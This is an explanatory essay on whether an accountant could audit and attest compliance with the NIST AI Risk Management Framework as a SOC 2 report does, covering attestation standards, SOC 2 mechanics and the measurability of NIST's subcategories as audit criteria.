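# Can compliance with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework be audited and attested like SOC 2?

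## What SOC 2 reports and the NIST AI framework are

SOC 2 is an audit report in which a certified public accountant gives a formal opinion on whether a company that runs systems for other businesses has adequate safeguards over those systems and the data in them. The AI Risk Management Framework is guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, on how organisations can manage the risks of artificial intelligence. Business customers often ask a software vendor for its SOC 2 report before they sign a contract. Some now want similar proof about AI, and the NIST framework is an obvious standard to use, but accountants have no established report that measures a company against it.

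Suppose a bank wants to buy contract-management software from ContractPodAI, a real vendor whose product uses AI. The bank has good reason to ask how the vendor manages AI risk, because its regulator may ask too. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI, with a section on risk from vendors. The vendor can hand over ContractPodAI's *2024 Type 2 SOC 2 Final Report* (2025), which covers the security, availability and confidentiality of its system. From it the bank can learn a good deal about who can get into the system and how the vendor protects confidential documents, but not how often the AI misreads an indemnity clause or what error rate the vendor would accept. ContractPodAI may well manage those risks carefully, but a buyer couldn't learn that from a SOC 2 report with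 this scope.

If the bank then asks for the NIST equivalent, the vendor has little to offer. *NIST AI RMF*, a page from the audit firm I.S. Partners, says the framework has no formal certification and points organisations to self-assessment. Accountants see this gap as a business opportunity. CPA Canada, the Canadian professional body, issued a press release about a joint paper with its American counterpart, *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025). It reported growing demand from "major players" for assurance on AI like that in SOC reports, but conceded that many firms were "still exploring" the service.

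### Attestation and the parties to it

Attestation is the accountants' term for work in which an independent practitioner reports on a subject, or on another party's statement about it, measured against criteria. It involves three parties. The responsible company, here ContractPodAI, runs the system being examined and answers for it. The practitioner, in the US a certified public accountant, gathers evidence and reports. The user, here the bank, reads the report and decides whether to buy. The responsible company usually hires and pays the practitioner, although the user is the one who needs the report.

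In a SOC 2 engagement, management makes a written "assertion" about its system and controls, and the accountant gives a separate opinion. O'Reilly's *Definitions of Terms*, a glossary from a guide for practitioners, defines an assertion as any declaration about whether the subject is in accordance with the criteria. A vendor that declares on its website that it follows the NIST framework has made something like an assertion, but it has not supplied an attestation, because nobody independent has reported on it.

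Assurance is the confidence that the practitioner's work gives the user, and it comes in levels. According to definitions that CAMICO, an insurer of accounting firms, reproduces for its clients, in an examination the practitioner collects enough evidence for reasonable assurance and then states an opinion. Reasonable assurance means high but not absolute confidence. In a review, the practitioner does less work, gives only limited assurance, and reports having found nothing that requires material changes. SOC 2 is an examination, so a buyer who asks for "something like SOC 2" for AI is asking for the more demanding type of engagement.

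The US attestation standards cover many subjects besides computer security. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* describes three layers of standards. The first applies to every attestation, the second depends on the type of engagement, and the third adds requirements for particular subjects where relevant. An accountant who examines a company's sustainability figures uses the same base layer as one who examines its data security. In principle, an examination of AI risk management could use it too, so any obstacles would come from something other than the base layer.

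### Why one report can serve many customers

ContractPodAI is a service organisation, the accounting term for a company that runs systems or processes on behalf of its customers. Payroll processors and cloud hosts are other examples. A bank that outsources work to such a company can no longer see the safeguards directly, but it still bears much of the risk. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) owns SOC 2 and writes the attestation standards behind it. Its page *System and Organization Controls* presents the reports as a way to assess "the risks associated with outsourcing services".

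Without a shared report, each customer would have to send its own auditors or take the vendor's word. A vendor with 400 customers could face 400 inspections of the same password rules. With SOC 2, the vendor pays for one examination against published criteria and gives the result to every customer. This works because customers want to know roughly the same thing, and the same safeguards protect everyone's data.

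That assumption is weaker for AI, because the harm from an error depends heavily on how the customer uses the model. One customer may use a language model to summarise meeting notes while another uses the same model to rank job applicants. In Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Richard Jackson of the accounting firm EY makes this point by comparing AI that books a vacation with AI that performs heart surgery, which differ in how much error is tolerable and which parts of a framework matter. A single report for all customers would have to account for these differences.

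SOC 2 is one of three related kinds of report. SOC 1 covers controls that affect customers' financial reporting, and SOC 3 covers the same subjects as SOC 2 in a form for general readers. SOC 2 reports come in two types. A Type 1 report covers the design of a company's safeguards at one date. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), for example, covers only the security of a platform that the AI evaluation organisation runs, as of 1 August 2025. A Type 2 report, like ContractPodAI's, also covers whether the safeguards operated over a period.

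### Criteria and controls

Criteria are the benchmarks against which an auditor measures the subject, and a control is a specific policy, procedure or technical measure by which a company meets a criterion. People who discuss AI audits often conflate the two. For SOC 2, the AICPA writes the criteria and the company designs its own controls. KPMG's white paper *SOC2* accordingly describes the report as an account of the controls management has put in place to meet the criteria, given the company's commitments to customers.

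Suppose a criterion requires a company to restrict access to sensitive data. One vendor might meet it by requiring a second login factor and closing the accounts of departing staff within a day. Another might keep the data on a network that only six engineers can reach. Both could pass. The opinion has a common meaning because every company must meet the same criterion. Since the controls can differ, a ten-person start-up and a multinational can use the same standard.

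The SOC 2 criteria are broad, and AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), which sets them out, says that applying them "requires judgment." It therefore adds "points of focus" to each criterion, which are examples of what the criterion may involve. They guide the company and the auditor but are not requirements.

The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is usually the core, and a company chooses which of the others to include. ContractPodAI left out processing integrity, which covers whether a system processes data completely and accurately. This category is the closest to a buyer's worry about AI errors, though it was not written with language models in mind.

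### The NIST framework

Congress directed NIST to develop the voluntary framework with the private and public sectors through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, according to NIST's published questions and answers. NIST issued a request for information, held three workshops and put a concept paper and two drafts out for comment. It released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023.

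The executive summary of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* describes the framework as "voluntary, rights-preserving, non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic". Organisations of any size can adopt it to varying degrees. The *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026), a handbook from the consultancy Data Science & Engineering Experts, notes that no financial regulator has adopted the framework as a rule, although regulators' expectations of banks and insurers overlap with it heavily.

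The first part of the framework lists the characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. It works reliably and safely, and it withstands attacks and faults. The people responsible for it are open about it and accountable for it, and others can understand how it reaches its results. It protects privacy and treats people fairly, which includes managing harmful bias. SOC 2 has categories for security and privacy and partly covers reliability, but it has no category for fairness or explainability.

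The second part, the "Core", contains the practices, in four groups that NIST calls functions. The contract software can illustrate each:

- Govern concerns the organisation as a whole: its policies, who answers for what, and how much risk it will accept. Under the item GOVERN 1.1, the vendor works out which laws apply to its AI and documents them.
- Map concerns the setting of a particular system. Under MAP 1.1, the vendor writes down what the tool is for, say to flag unusual clauses for a lawyer to check, and where customers will use it.
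- Measure concerns testing. Under MEASURE 2.11, the vendor evaluates fairness and bias. It might test whether the tool flags small suppliers' contracts more often than large ones' for no good reason.
- Manage concerns what the organisation does about the risks it has found. Under MANAGE 2.4, the vendor has a way to switch the tool off if it behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and someone with the job of doing so.

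Govern applies to everything an organisation does with AI, while the other three functions can be applied to one system at a time. Each function is divided into categories and then into subcategories, which are one-sentence outcomes like those above. *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, a practitioner's cross-reference (Saxton, 2026), lists 72 subcategories. If an auditor used the framework as SOC 2 auditors use the AICPA's document, the subcategories would have to serve as the criteria, and the company would supply the controls. MEASURE 2.11 does not name a test or a pass mark, and whether such wording is precise enough for an audit is a separate question.

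NIST also publishes "profiles", which adapt the framework to a technology or a sector. The most important so far, the Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile of 26 July 2024, covers systems that produce text, images and other content. It identifies risks that these systems create or worsen, such as confident false statements, and proposes actions to manage those risks. Like the framework, it is voluntary.

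### A revision in progress

Version 1.0 was still current in early December 2026, nearly four years after its release, and no revised text had appeared. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". Slides that NIST (2026) presented to an advisory committee in March 2026 listed the revised framework as future work. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page carried a notice that version 1.0 "is being revised" and mentioned an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

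Some of the edits would change the Core. The category GOVERN 3 is about workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and it seems unlikely to survive the instruction in its present form. A claim to follow "the NIST framework" could soon refer to either of two texts, so an auditor would have to name the version used. SOC 2 auditors already do this. METR's report, for example, identifies the 2017 edition of the criteria, with its later revisions to the points of focus.

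The spread of AI agents also puts pressure on the framework. In *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives*, a talk at a standards conference in mid-2026, the head of NIST's AI standards division called governance approaches designed for predictive AI "brittle" now that agents plan and carry out tasks by themselves (Schlenoff, 2026). The talk also noted that there were no consensus standards for agents yet. Schlenoff did not single out the framework, but version 1.0 predates the wide use of agents.

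A change of vocabulary may also confuse readers looking up these documents. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" and "AI" with "SI". The OCC's guide for bank examiners accordingly uses the term "Super Intelligence", though it covers ordinary uses such as fraud detection and customer service. Dickey's *AI by any other name*, an analysis for a privacy professionals' association, notes that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Giella (2026) reported in December, in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, that agencies had applied the order unevenly. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page updated the day after the order, has a new title but still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name.

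### Three things "NIST compliant" can mean

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance that sets no pass mark, so strictly speaking a company cannot comply with it. Vendors and buyers still talk about compliance, by which they can mean three quite different things.

The weakest claim is that the company has a process. ContractPodAI, for example, might have an AI policy, a list of its AI systems and a written rule that staff test every new model before release. An outsider could check most of this by reading documents and interviewing a few people. A company can also make the claim without an outsider. Saxton, for instance, compared the 72 subcategories with AI controls Saxton had designed and judged that the controls met 47 directly and 25 in part. Such a mapping is useful for planning, but it compares two documents and contains no evidence of what any company does.

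A stronger claim is that the process works, meaning that staff tested each model released during the year, someone with authority read the results, and a bad result delayed the release. To support this claim, an auditor needs records from the period and must independently choose which ones to examine. A Type 2 SOC 2 report makes this kind of claim about security.

Buyers probably care most about whether an AI system is safe, and a sound process does not guarantee that it will behave safely. A vendor could follow every step and still release a model that fails in a way nobody thought to test. A company with a clean SOC 2 report can also suffer a breach, but there is reason to think the gap between process and outcome is wider for AI. NIST warns in its executive summary that the data behind AI systems can change "significantly and unexpectedly", affecting trustworthiness in ways that are hard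 to understand, and that the systems' complexity makes failures difficult to detect. Accountants have not settled whether they would report on a system's behaviour or on the process behind it. Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA told the Journal of Accountancy that engagements on how a system functions seemed more likely at companies that develop AI, and engagements on governance at those that deploy it.

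The question is whether an independent accountant could examine a company's AI risk management against the NIST framework and give an opinion that buyers could rely on as they do a SOC 2 report. An attestation has several parts, and a problem with any of them could make this unworkable. The criteria must be precise enough that two competent auditors would reach similar conclusions, or someone must supply better ones. The company must be able to describe its AI system and define the limits of the audit, even when another firm owns the model. The auditor needs tests that produce real evidence, the skill to run them, and independence from the client who pays. The report must make clear which of the three claims it supports. Compulsory audits of algorithms and online platforms provide some evidence of how this works in practice. The developers of the most advanced models are the hardest case.

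## How a SOC 2 examination is carried out

In a SOC 2 examination, a company describes its system, and an accounting firm checks the description, tests the controls, and issues a written opinion. The process begins when the firm agrees to take on the company and sometimes lasts more than a year.

### The attestation standards

AT-C 105 contains the general requirements of the attestation standards, including the conditions for accepting the work, and AT-C 205 adds the rules for examinations. According to Safari Books Online's *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements*, the auditor must establish whether the subject, measured against the criteria, is "free from material misstatement". A misstatement is material if it could reasonably affect what a reader of the report decides.

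A SOC 2 examination requires the same reasonable assurance as an audit of financial statements, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026). A company can't order a cheaper SOC 2 with limited assurance, because the standards bar accountants from performing a review of internal control, according to a footnote in the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020).

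SOC 2 has no section of its own in the standards, unlike SOC 1, which has AT-C 320. The audit firm Linford & Co lists only AT-C 105 and AT-C 205 as the standards for a SOC 2 examination, and the AICPA supplements them with criteria and a guide for auditors. Since SOC 2 is widely used without its own section, accountants could probably build an AI report without one too.

AT-C 205 also requires a written assertion from the company, which can be hard to make when the subject is new. *Providing flexibility to CPAs performing attestation*, an article from the Minnesota accountants' society (MNCPA), describes how the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board responded with a separate "direct examination", in which the auditor does the measuring, so the company need not make an assertion. SOC 2 examinations still use an assertion, but an opinion on AI might not need one.

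The board proposed a revision of these rules in February 2026. It would bring the requirements on evidence and risk assessment closer to those for financial audits and make auditors pay more attention to fraud and breaches of the law. The Journal of Accountancy article also describes new requirements for cases where management has hired a specialist to measure the subject. These could matter for AI, since a specialist may well be the one who measured a model's error rate. The proposal includes new sections on sustainability information but none on AI. (Draft criteria for AI, which also appeared in 2026, are a separate project.)

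The AICPA's *Summary of comments on proposed SSAEs on attest and sustainability* (2026) records 23 responses by the 30 June deadline. In one of them, the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026), which audits federal spending for Congress, agreed that the draft brings examinations into line with financial audits, but asked for a plan to keep them in line whenever the audit rules change. Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Updates to Attestation Standards* that the board expects to adopt the revision in 2027. Firms could adopt it early, but it would apply only to engagements that begin on or after 15 June 2029, so an AI attestation launched before that date could run entirely under the present rules.

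### Acceptance and scope

The auditor must first decide whether an examination is possible. CPA Exam Coach's *Attestation Engagement Reports A20-238x*, a set of study notes, lists six preconditions. The responsible company must accept responsibility for the subject, and the subject must be appropriate. Suitable criteria must exist and be available to readers. The auditor must expect to find the necessary evidence, plan to report in writing, and be independent. The audit firm also vets the client. Linford & Co warns that a report can have very little value for its users, which puts the auditor's reputation at risk.

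Before accepting a client, an auditor must determine that the criteria are suitable. This takes little thought for SOC 2, because an AICPA committee wrote the criteria, put them out for public comment and concluded that they were suitable. An auditor using another framework would have to assess its criteria and also check whether the company keeps the records needed for testing.

The company then chooses its Trust Services categories. Only security is compulsory, according to Crowe's *Upgrading and refining your SOC 2 report*. The data centre operator Digital Realty included security and availability in its report for 2023, which makes sense for a business that sells power, cooling and physical security. A payroll processor would have more reason to add processing integrity, since its customers care whether pay is calculated correctly.

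A company may leave out a whole category, such as privacy, but it has much less choice within the categories it includes. The AICPA document requires the auditor to address every criterion in an included category, except where one is irrelevant to the service. For example, one privacy criterion concerns how a company collects personal information, and it doesn't apply to a company that collects none directly from the people concerned. The NIST framework has no such requirement to address every relevant criterion.

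### The Trust Services Criteria

Every SOC 2 report covers the 33 "common criteria", which the AICPA groups into nine series. A report on security alone covers only these. Each of the other four categories adds criteria of its own.

| Series | Subject | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| CC1 | Control environment: integrity, board oversight, competent staff | COSO |
| CC2 | Communication and information | COSO |
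| CC3 | Risk assessment | COSO |
| CC4 | Monitoring of controls | COSO |
| CC5 | Design and use of control activities | COSO |
| CC6 | Logical and physical access | AICPA |
| CC7 | System operations, including security incidents | AICPA |
| CC8 | Change management | AICPA |
| CC9 | Risk mitigation, including disruption and vendors | AICPA |

COSO is the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a private body whose framework for internal control has 17 principles. American listed companies commonly use the framework to meet the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's requirement that they evaluate their controls over financial reporting. The AICPA turned each principle into one criterion, and these 17 criteria make up the first five series. The other four series expand on a single COSO principle, that a company should put its policies into action through procedures. More than half of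 the common criteria are therefore general principles of internal control, and would need little change for a company whose main risk was a faulty model.

Some SOC 2 criteria are very broad. CC1.1 reads, in full, "The entity demonstrates a commitment to integrity and ethical values." An auditor can't measure that directly, so they look at what the company has done about it, such as whether new staff signed the code of conduct and whether anyone followed up on breaches. Accountants regularly sign opinions that rest partly on CC1.1, so broad wording alone doesn't disqualify a framework from use in an audit.

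The AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022 but left the criteria unchanged (Colby, 2023, *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*). One addition covers recovering laptops and other devices from people who no longer need them. The audit firm Baker Tilly notes in its summary of the revision that the points remain optional. Yet Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* calls the new points "requirements" and reports that the firm spent a year helping clients meet them. Wolf & Company is wrong about the rule, but a company whose auditor thinks this way will probably do what the points suggest, so optional guidance can become an expected list of controls without any change to the criteria.

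### The description and the assertion

A SOC 2 report contains a long description of the system, and management is responsible for that description. It covers the services, the people, software and data behind them, and the controls. The description has its own criteria, DC section 200, which are separate from the Trust Services Criteria. A company with excellent controls could still fail to meet DC 200 if it described them misleadingly.

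DC 200 has nine criteria. When they were new, the accounting firm Plante Moran identified two additions as especially significant in *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019). One requires the company to disclose its principal service commitments and system requirements. Commitments are the company's promises to customers, usually made in contracts, service-level agreements or public statements such as a privacy notice. System requirements are how the system must work to keep those promises and to comply with relevant laws and industry guidelines. The other addition requires the company to disclose certain system incidents, so a reader can learn about a serious failure even if the company has since fixed the cause. The description must also cover suppliers whose controls the company relies on.

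Linford & Co says that the auditor often drafts the description for management, and the company then checks it for completeness and accuracy. This is convenient for a small company that has never seen a SOC 2 report, but it means the auditor gives an opinion on its own writing.

Management also signs the assertion, which in a Type 2 report states that the description meets the description criteria, that the controls were suitably designed, and that they operated effectively throughout the period. The auditor's opinion covers the same three claims. The accounting software company Mango dated its assertion 26 January 2026, eight weeks after the period it covers ended, according to Mango Practice's *Mango 2025 Type 2 SOC 2 Final Report* (2026). ContractPodAI dated its assertion 7 October 2024, a week after its period ended. If its auditor finished at about the same time, most of the testing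 must have taken place during the year.

### One control, from criterion to report

When someone leaves a company, their login should stop working. Otherwise a resentful former employee can still read customers' files, or a thief can use an account that nobody is watching. The relevant criterion, CC6.2, requires a company to remove users' credentials "when user access is no longer authorized". It doesn't set a deadline or specify who should remove them.

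Suppose a software vendor has 300 employees, 48 of whom left during the year. The vendor wrote a control that requires its IT department to disable all of a departing employee's accounts within one business day of their last day at work. The vendor chose that deadline itself.

The auditor starts with a risk assessment, asking how the control could fail without anyone noticing. Here a manager has to tell the personnel department about a departure, and the personnel department has to tell IT, so either message could get lost. Contractors are a further risk, because they may have accounts without appearing in the personnel records. An automatic link between the personnel and login systems would remove some of these risks, and the auditor would then check more closely whether the link worked.

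The auditor next assesses the control's design by reading the procedure, interviewing the people who carry it out and following one departure from the resignation letter to the closed account. The design is adequate if the control would satisfy CC6.2 when everyone follows the procedure. A one-day deadline for closing accounts would probably be adequate, but a 90-day deadline probably wouldn't, however reliably IT met it. A procedure that covered only employees would leave a gap, because CC6.2 also applies to external users whose access the company administers.

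To test whether the control operated throughout the period, the auditor needs a complete list of leavers. It should come from personnel or payroll records, since a list from IT might omit the people IT forgot. The auditor picks 25 of the 48 and compares each person's last day with when the system recorded the account as disabled. IT met the deadline for 24 of them, but one account stayed open for 19 days.

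In the part of the report that covers tests and results, all this work might shrink to one line:

| Criterion | Control | Auditor's test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC6.2 | IT disables all accounts of a departing employee within one business day of the last day at work. | Compared personnel records with account records for 25 of the 48 employees who left during the period. | Deviation noted. IT disabled the accounts of 1 of the 25 employees after 19 days. |

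The auditor then has to decide how much the deviation matters. The auditor checks whether anyone used the account during the 19 days, and whether the cause, such as a new manager who didn't know the procedure, probably affected other leavers too. Another control may also have limited the damage. One point of focus under CC6.2 is a periodic review of who has access, so if the vendor's monthly review found the account, the auditor may conclude that the vendor still met CC6.2. The opinion then stays clean, but the report still lists the deviation. If IT had missed the deadline for seven of the 25, the auditor would find it much harder to conclude that the vendor met CC6.2.

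The auditor can reach a clear result because the control sets a deadline and both events leave dated records. The auditor could not have determined from CC6.2 alone whether 19 days was too long. The company wrote its own control precisely enough for an auditor to determine that it had failed, and an audit of AI risk management would need controls written in the same way.

### Type 1 and Type 2

A Type 1 examination stops after the design stage, so its report contains no tests of operation. In the leaver example, a buyer reading it would learn that the vendor had a sensible procedure, but not about the account that stayed open for 19 days. Companies often get a Type 1 report first because they can get one soon after introducing their controls.

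The value of a Type 2 report depends on the length of the period it covers. The Mango and ContractPodAI reports each cover 12 months. The QuesTek Innovations (2025) report, also Type 2, covers only the three months from 27 November 2023 to 26 February 2024. A quarterly access review would happen about once in that time. A small company might have no leavers, and the auditor could then report only that the control for leavers never had to operate. This would be a bigger problem for AI. A vendor that releases two new models a year could easily release none in three months, so the auditor could not test whether it follows its rule about testing models before release.

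### The opinion

The auditor can give four kinds of opinion:

- An unqualified opinion is the clean one. The auditor concludes that all three of management's claims hold in all material respects.
- A qualified opinion is clean except for a specific matter, which the auditor describes. If the vendor had failed to close leavers' accounts reliably for most of the year but everything else was in order, this would be the likely result.
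- An adverse opinion means that the problems are so serious and widespread that management's claims don't hold.
- A disclaimer means that the auditor could not get enough evidence to form an opinion. The AICPA's guide for auditors includes a model of one, the AICPA's *Illustrative Service Auditor's Report for a Type 2 Examination*, for an auditor who has had to disclaim because of a limit on the scope of the work.

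A vendor still has a SOC 2 report if the auditor's opinion is qualified or even adverse, so a buyer who only checks that the report exists learns very little.

In a clean opinion, the auditor concludes that the controls provide reasonable assurance that the company achieved its service commitments and system requirements, based on the applicable criteria (*Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, 2022). The controls only make a broken commitment unlikely, and the auditor has only reasonable assurance that they do so, so a clean opinion does not guarantee that nothing went wrong. Some SOC 2 reports are also poor work, which the form of the opinion does not prevent.

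### Who may use the report

A SOC 2 report is a restricted-use document, meant for the company itself and for people who know enough about the system to understand the report, such as customers, business partners and regulators. Prospective customers with that knowledge may also use it. The AICPA reasons that a list of tests and deviations can mislead someone who doesn't know what customers must do themselves or which risks the controls were meant to address.

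The restriction concerns who should rely on the report, and companies can still publish it, as Mango, QuesTek and ContractPodAI have done on their websites. A SOC 3 report, the version for general readers, contains an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively but leaves out the detailed tests and results. Its readers wouldn't learn about the former employee whose account stayed open, so they have to trust the auditor's judgement that it didn't matter.

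### What the company decides for itself

The company can design its own controls because the criteria are "outcome-based", as the AICPA puts it in a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, *Request for Comment on Proposed Rule, Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2022). According to the letter, a company is supposed to work out its requirements and objectives, identify what threatens them, estimate the risks, and then operate controls that reduce those risks to an acceptable level. The NIST framework takes a similar approach.

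The company also has considerable influence over the outcome it must achieve. Many of the criteria contain the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives". According to the AICPA document, those objectives in a SOC 2 examination are the company's commitments to customers and its system requirements, so the auditor measures the company partly against its own promises.

Availability is the clearest case, because the AICPA says this category "does not, in itself, set a minimum acceptable performance level". One cloud host might promise customers 99.9% uptime, which allows just under nine hours of downtime a year. Another might promise 95%, which allows more than 18 days. Both can receive a clean opinion, and the second may get one more easily. A buyer comparing the two services' reliability has to read the commitments in the description.

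A company can't promise whatever it likes, because its system requirements come partly from laws and industry guidelines, and the auditor can reject a control whose design is too weak. Customers also negotiate contracts, and a hosting company that offered 95% uptime would lose most of them to competitors. Security buyers have had years to learn which promises are normal, and everyone understands an hour of downtime the same way.

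Buyers of AI have much less information to rely on. If a vendor of contract software has promised nothing about how often its model misreads a clause, an auditor has no such commitment to test, even if the vendor adds processing integrity to its SOC 2 report. A promise to customers that the vendor follows the NIST framework would be a commitment, but a SOC 2 auditor would consider it only as far as it concerned the categories in the report. None of the five SOC 2 categories covers fairness or explainability, so an opinion on those subjects would need other criteria.

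## Whether the NIST framework can serve as audit criteria

An auditor could already use parts of the NIST framework as criteria, but probably not the whole framework as written. Some subcategories are concrete enough to test, but many others let the company choose the measure, the pass mark or both, so two vendors with very different standards could get the same clean opinion. Someone would have to set those measures and pass marks before an opinion was worth much to a buyer. NIST has partly solved a similar problem before, in its security rules for defence contractors.

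### What makes criteria suitable

Under AT-C 105, criteria must be suitable, and the report's readers must have access to them. The AICPA lists four attributes of suitable criteria:

- Relevance means that the criteria bear on the subject of the report.
- Objectivity means that they are free from bias.
- Measurability means that they allow reasonably consistent measurements, in numbers or in words.
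- Completeness means that a report based on them omits nothing that could reasonably affect its readers' decisions.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, still maintains an older version of the standard, *AT Section 101*, that explains measurability in more detail. It requires criteria to be precise enough that competent people using them will ordinarily get materially similar results. An accountant should turn the work down if the criteria are "so subjective or vague" that this can't happen. Accountants may still disagree sometimes because the work takes judgement, and the acceptable range of results is wider for a forecast than for last year's investment returns. The rule applies at every level of assurance, including the limited assurance of a review.

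Under the same section, criteria that expert groups develop through due process, including public comment, "ordinarily should be considered suitable". This is a good argument for using NIST's text, because NIST consulted the public on its drafts and so looks like the kind of group the rule covers.

This presumption helps, but an auditor couldn't rely on it alone. It covers criteria, whereas NIST wrote the framework as guidance and cautions in its *AI RMF Core* (2023) that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist". The bar on vague criteria also applies to texts that went through public comment. FRAS Canada's *Suitable criteria*, a page from the Canadian accounting and auditing standard-setters, similarly directs practitioners to check suitability with particular care when a framework sets out high-level principles. It also directs them not to presume suitability for criteria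 that are neither established nor prescribed by law. Some US state laws refer to the NIST framework, but a reference in a statute doesn't add the pass/fail threshold that the framework lacks.

### Relevance, objectivity, completeness and availability

The framework is plainly relevant to a report on how a company manages AI risk, but less relevant to one on how a single AI system behaves. For example, whether staff received training in AI risk is only weak evidence of how often an AI tool misreads a contract clause.

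NIST doesn't sell AI systems or audit services, so it has no obvious reason to make the framework easy to pass. The risk to objectivity is that companies may choose criteria that suit them, because NIST lets an organisation select from among the categories and subcategories. A vendor that had never tested its product for bias could leave out MEASURE 2.11 and ask an auditor for an opinion on the rest. The remaining criteria would still be in NIST's wording, but the selection would favour the vendor.

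Choosing only some subcategories also makes the criteria less complete, because a buyer may care about one that was left out. The pending revision of AT-C 105 could make such omissions harder to hide. The audit firm RSM commented on the draft in its copy of the AICPA's *Response Template for Exposure Draft of Proposed SSAE* (2026). The version of one paragraph that RSM submitted lets an accountant describe a subject as "in accordance with" or "based on" criteria only if the subject complies with all of the criteria's relevant requirements. Under such a rule, a company that chose 20 of the 72 subcategories couldn't get a report that simply named the NIST framework.

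This problem is fairly easy to fix. Whoever ran an AI attestation could copy the SOC 2 rule and require companies to meet every subcategory or explain why it is irrelevant. The full set covers suppliers, monitoring of systems in use, feedback from outsiders and the retirement of old systems, so completeness would no longer be the main worry.

Anyone can download the framework for free, so it meets the requirement that criteria be available to readers. But if a company supplies its own pass mark and the auditor uses it as a criterion, readers need access to that too. Under the PCAOB text, the company or the auditor can publish such criteria in the report. A vendor couldn't keep its error threshold secret from customers and also use it as a criterion in a report meant for them.

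The remaining attribute is measurability, and here the answer depends heavily on which subcategory the auditor looks at.

### An inventory that an auditor can check

GOVERN 1.6 begins, "Mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems". An auditor can ask for the inventory, see who maintains it and check it against other records. Suppose a vendor's inventory lists 14 systems, but a year of invoices from AI suppliers shows that the marketing department pays for two more. The mechanism missed those two, and any competent auditor who looked at the invoices would notice.

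Even this subcategory needs some preparation. The definition of an AI system in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) covers machine-based systems that generate predictions, recommendations or decisions. That includes spam filters, so the company would need its own rule about what belongs on the list. GOVERN 1.6 also requires the company to provide resources for the inventory mechanisms according to its risk priorities, and two auditors could easily disagree about whether half of one employee's time was enough. Still, these difficulties are ordinary, and SOC 2 auditors deal with similar ones when they check a list of laptops.

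An accountant who has audited a code of conduct or a change procedure knows how to examine much of the Govern function. For example, under GOVERN 2.1 the company documents roles and lines of communication, and under GOVERN 1.7 it has procedures for taking AI systems out of service.

### A pass mark that the company sets

MEASURE 2.6 requires the company to demonstrate that the system is safe, that it can fail safely, and that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". Residual risk is what remains after the company has taken precautions, and risk tolerance is how much risk the company is ready to bear. MAP 1.5 requires the company to determine and document its tolerances, but neither subcategory limits how high they can be. NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance".

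Suppose two companies make contract software. The first decides that its tool may miss at most 2% of indemnity clauses, but tests show that it misses 3%. The second tolerates 20%, and its tool misses 15%. The first company fails this part of MEASURE 2.6 and the second passes, although the second company's tool misses five times as many clauses. An auditor could easily measure either company against its own tolerance, and two auditors would agree. But a buyer who saw only the auditors' opinions would choose the worse tool.

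A lax risk tolerance can also reduce the work a company has to do, because under GOVERN 1.3 the company bases its level of risk management activity on that tolerance. The second company could therefore argue that its tool needs fewer tests as well as a lower pass mark.

NIST puts some limits on the risk tolerance an organisation can set. It advises organisations to follow existing rules on tolerance where these exist and to define a "reasonable" tolerance where they don't. It also advises them to stop developing or deploying a system whose risks are unacceptable, for example because severe harm is already occurring. An auditor could cite these passages to reject an absurd tolerance, such as allowing a medical tool to miss half of all tumours. The passages would be much less help in deciding whether contract software may miss 2% or 20% of indemnity clauses. "Reasonable" is a workable standard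 where a profession has years of shared practice, but contract software has little of that so far.

### MEASURE 2.11 and fairness

MEASURE 2.11 requires that fairness and bias, as the company identified them under Map, "are evaluated and results are documented". An auditor can read this in two ways, neither satisfactory.

MEASURE 2.11, which requires a company to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results, is easy to audit if read literally. The auditor asks for the evaluation and the document, and the company passes if both exist. It would pass even if the document showed that a hiring tool rejected nearly every woman who applied, because the subcategory doesn't require a good result. Other subcategories require a response to risks, but MANAGE 1.3, for instance, covers only the risks that the company has deemed a high priority.

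The auditor could instead read the sentence by its purpose and ask whether the evaluation was adequate for this tool and whether the result was acceptable. A buyer would want to know both. To answer, the auditor needs a definition of fairness, a suitable test and a pass mark. Two competent auditors could choose different ones and reach opposite conclusions, so this reading fails the test of measurability. The literal reading is measurable but gives the buyer almost no useful information.

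The same difficulty affects much of Measure. Six of the 13 subcategories in MEASURE 2, including those on privacy, security and environmental impact, require only that the company assess a matter and document it. Only MEASURE 2.5, on validity and reliability, and MEASURE 2.6, on safety, clearly require the system to reach a standard. MEASURE 1.1 lets a company document the characteristics that it "will not – or cannot –" measure. That is sensible advice for an honest engineering team, but a reluctant company could use it to avoid an awkward test.

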